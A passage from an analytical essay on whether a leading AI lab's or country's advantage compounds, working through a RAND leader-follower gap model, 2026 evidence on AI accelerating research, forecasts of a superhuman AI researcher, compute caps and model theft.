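Whitfill and colleagues make a stronger assumption in their forecast of time horizons: that compute is the only thing limiting the development of better methods. This rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. They acknowledge that their forecast would stop working once such a process began. The assumption is convenient because it ties progress directly to the growth of compute, but nobody has yet shown how much compute limits progress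 when most of the researchers are AI models.

### Whether a lead compounds

Anthropic argues that a lead in AI capability will compound. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and so discover better methods, which make its compute more productive. Anthropic expects this loop to speed up as AI models do more of the research, producing a durable lead.

Even if the loop exists, it may be too weak to accelerate progress. With an exponent of 0.51, doubling a lab's effective compute makes its research 1.4 times as fast. If the next doubling also takes 1.4 times as much work, because the easy discoveries are gone, it takes as long as the last one. The loop accelerates progress only if each doubling takes less than 1.4 times as much work as the one before. Even then, it widens the lead only if the leader's discoveries don't reach the follower quickly.

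Sytsma's RAND report gives the most detailed model of such feedback. It compares two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- the technology gap Δ*x*, the difference in how productive each side's methods and AI systems are
- the deployment gap Δ*z*, the difference in how widely each economy uses AI
- the hardware gap Δ*h*, the difference in the capacity to run it

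All three are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means parity and a gap of 2.3 means a ratio of 10 to 1. Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year by

change in Δ*x* = *λ*x · Δ*x* + *β* · min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)

change in Δ*z* = *λ*z · Δ*z* + *ρ* · Δ*x* − *τ* · max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)

change in Δ*h* = *λ*h · Δ*h* + *μ* · Δ*y*.

Here Δ*y* is the gap in income per person, which grows with the technology and deployment gaps. The coefficients have these meanings:

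| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *λ*x | Effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI builds better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λ*z | Speed at which the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λ*h | Speed at which the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
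| *ρ* | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a shortage of hardware limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If both sides have enough hardware, the gaps close when *λ*x + *λ*z is negative and

*λ*x · *λ*z > *β* · *ρ*.

The left side measures how fast copying and imitation erode a lead. The right side measures a feedback loop in which wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, which then attracts more users. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. Suppose that *λ*x and *λ*z are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the loop is too weak to offset this erosion, and the gaps eventually halve every seven years. If both are 0.3, the gaps eventually double every seven years. A fairly small difference in the strength of the feedback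 therefore determines whether the follower catches up or falls permanently behind.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead turn its higher income into more chips, use them to run more AI, learn from that use and earn still more. Copying no longer stops the gap from growing if

*β* · *μ* > *λ*x · (*λ*h + *μ*).

With *λ*x and *λ*h at −0.2 and the strongest learning effect in the simulations, the leader's hardware advantage sustains itself only if *μ* exceeds 0.033. By Sytsma's conversion, the leader would have to invest about 3% of annual output in AI hardware in response to the income gap. That is around ten times the 0.3% in Sytsma's business-as-usual case, which represents the spending trend in 2025 and is the low end of the range. The high end, 10%, represents a wartime mobilisation.

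The compute ratio does not appear in these conditions. In this model, the ratio sets the initial gap, and the strength of the feedback determines whether that gap grows. If gaps shrink, the follower catches up even when the leader starts with ten times its hardware. If gaps grow, a leader that starts with twice as much can become dominant, and a larger initial ratio only makes the gap reach a dangerous size sooner. The length of the head start also had little effect on whether the gap closed. About a fifth of the simulations converged whether it lasted 3 or 24 months.

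### What the simulations assume

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the coefficients at random from the ranges in the table. The gaps closed in about 21% of them. In 51%, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in the remaining 28% the gaps were growing but had not reached that level. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter essay on the report, Sytsma takes these results as evidence that lasting dominance doesn't require exceptional assumptions.

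But the choice of ranges produces much of this result. *λ*x is positive in five-eighths of its range, and whenever it is positive, the gaps grow whatever the other coefficients are, so at least 62% of the simulations had to diverge. Among the roughly 1,500 with a negative *λ*x, more than half converged, and only 82 reached the hundredfold gap. If better AI will not keep widening the technology gap by itself, the simulations suggest that extreme dominance is unlikely.

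The upper limit for *λ*x is also hard to justify. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of this progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up, which gives 0.53 a year. A constant speed-up would widen the logarithmic gap by the same amount each year. The model instead multiplies 0.53 by the existing gap, so the gap widens faster every year. That requires the leader's speed advantage to keep growing, which is the point in dispute.

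Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income had reached five times its own. The stronger response combined measures to slow the leader's technology, restrict its hardware and weaken its ability to learn from use. At full strength, it prevented 93% of the hundredfold income gaps that arose without self-improving AI, but only 12% of those that arose with it. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 without, so governments might have time to react. The model covers only income, leaving out military power, alliances and third countries, any of which could stop a richer state from imposing its will.

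### Whether AI already speeds up research

Anthropic's argument holds only if AI speeds up research in practice, and does so more at the leading lab than at its rivals. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed.

In October, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described no significant speed-up in the company's own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which Google credited to more compute and organisational investment.

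A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a lab can release models more often without improving them faster. Still, a speed-up that began in the autumn would not have shown up in the October report.

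In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, rightly objects that this figure measures how long the agents run and gives little information about discoveries. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because research has many bottlenecks.

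In November, OpenAI reported that its agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those involving writing complex code for running models.

As a rough calculation, suppose agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest as before. The work would take 54% as long, so the staff would in effect be 1.85 times as productive. With the exponent of 0.47 for talent, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. The true figure could be lower, since people choose which tasks to give to agents and have to check the results. It could also be higher if cheap agents let researchers try ideas they would otherwise have ignored.

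The strongest evidence for a speed-up concerns Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With the exponent of 0.47, employees would have to be about 3.1 times as productive to speed up progress that much.

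Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, changed their forecasts sharply as a result. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Their new forecast uses several methods, and most of them point to 2027 or the first half of 2028. But METR's estimate influenced the forecast most, and it has a wide range. At the low end, AI would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

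People inside the labs also think automation is close. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies wrote a letter in July 2026 calling on the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The letter implies that the companies are close to fully automating their research. Employees see unpublished results, but they may also share their employers' optimism.

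### What the speed-up does to the gap

Faster progress at the leading lab widens its lead only if the follower speeds up less. One version of the calculation by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI made progress at Anthropic 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. In November, a follower six months behind would have AI tools as good as Anthropic's were in May, and so a speed-up of 1.2. Anthropic would progress about 1.4 times as fast as the follower, and its lead would grow each year by five months of the follower's progress. With METR's lowest estimate the gain is close to zero, and with its highest it is about a year.

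So far there is no clear sign of this in the lag between countries, which Freedom Frequency estimated at six to nine months in November. But a gain of five months a year would have added at most two or three months since May, too little to detect given the uncertainty in the measured lags.

Selling access to the models also reduces the effect, because a follower that can rent the leader's latest coding agent speeds up too. The leader can avoid this by keeping its best research models to itself, but it then gives up the revenue they would have earned.

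Limits on the compute a lab gives to research could be used to control the speed of this process. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and move most of it out of capabilities research. They estimate that capping this research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself, by about a year. In one example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% would make the research about half as fast with the exponent of 0.51, and slower still with 0.75. If the intelligence explosion were a year away, halving the speed of research would delay it by about a year, so their estimate fits the lower exponent well.

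Theft could erase a lead that took years to build. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights. Parrack calls America's lead in research "functionally illusory" if rivals can take most of it overnight. But a thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. At the national compute ratio of 9 to 1, America could run nine times as many copies of the same model. With the exponent of 0.51, those copies and the chips for their experiments would make its research about three times as fast as China's, so America could start to pull ahead again immediately.
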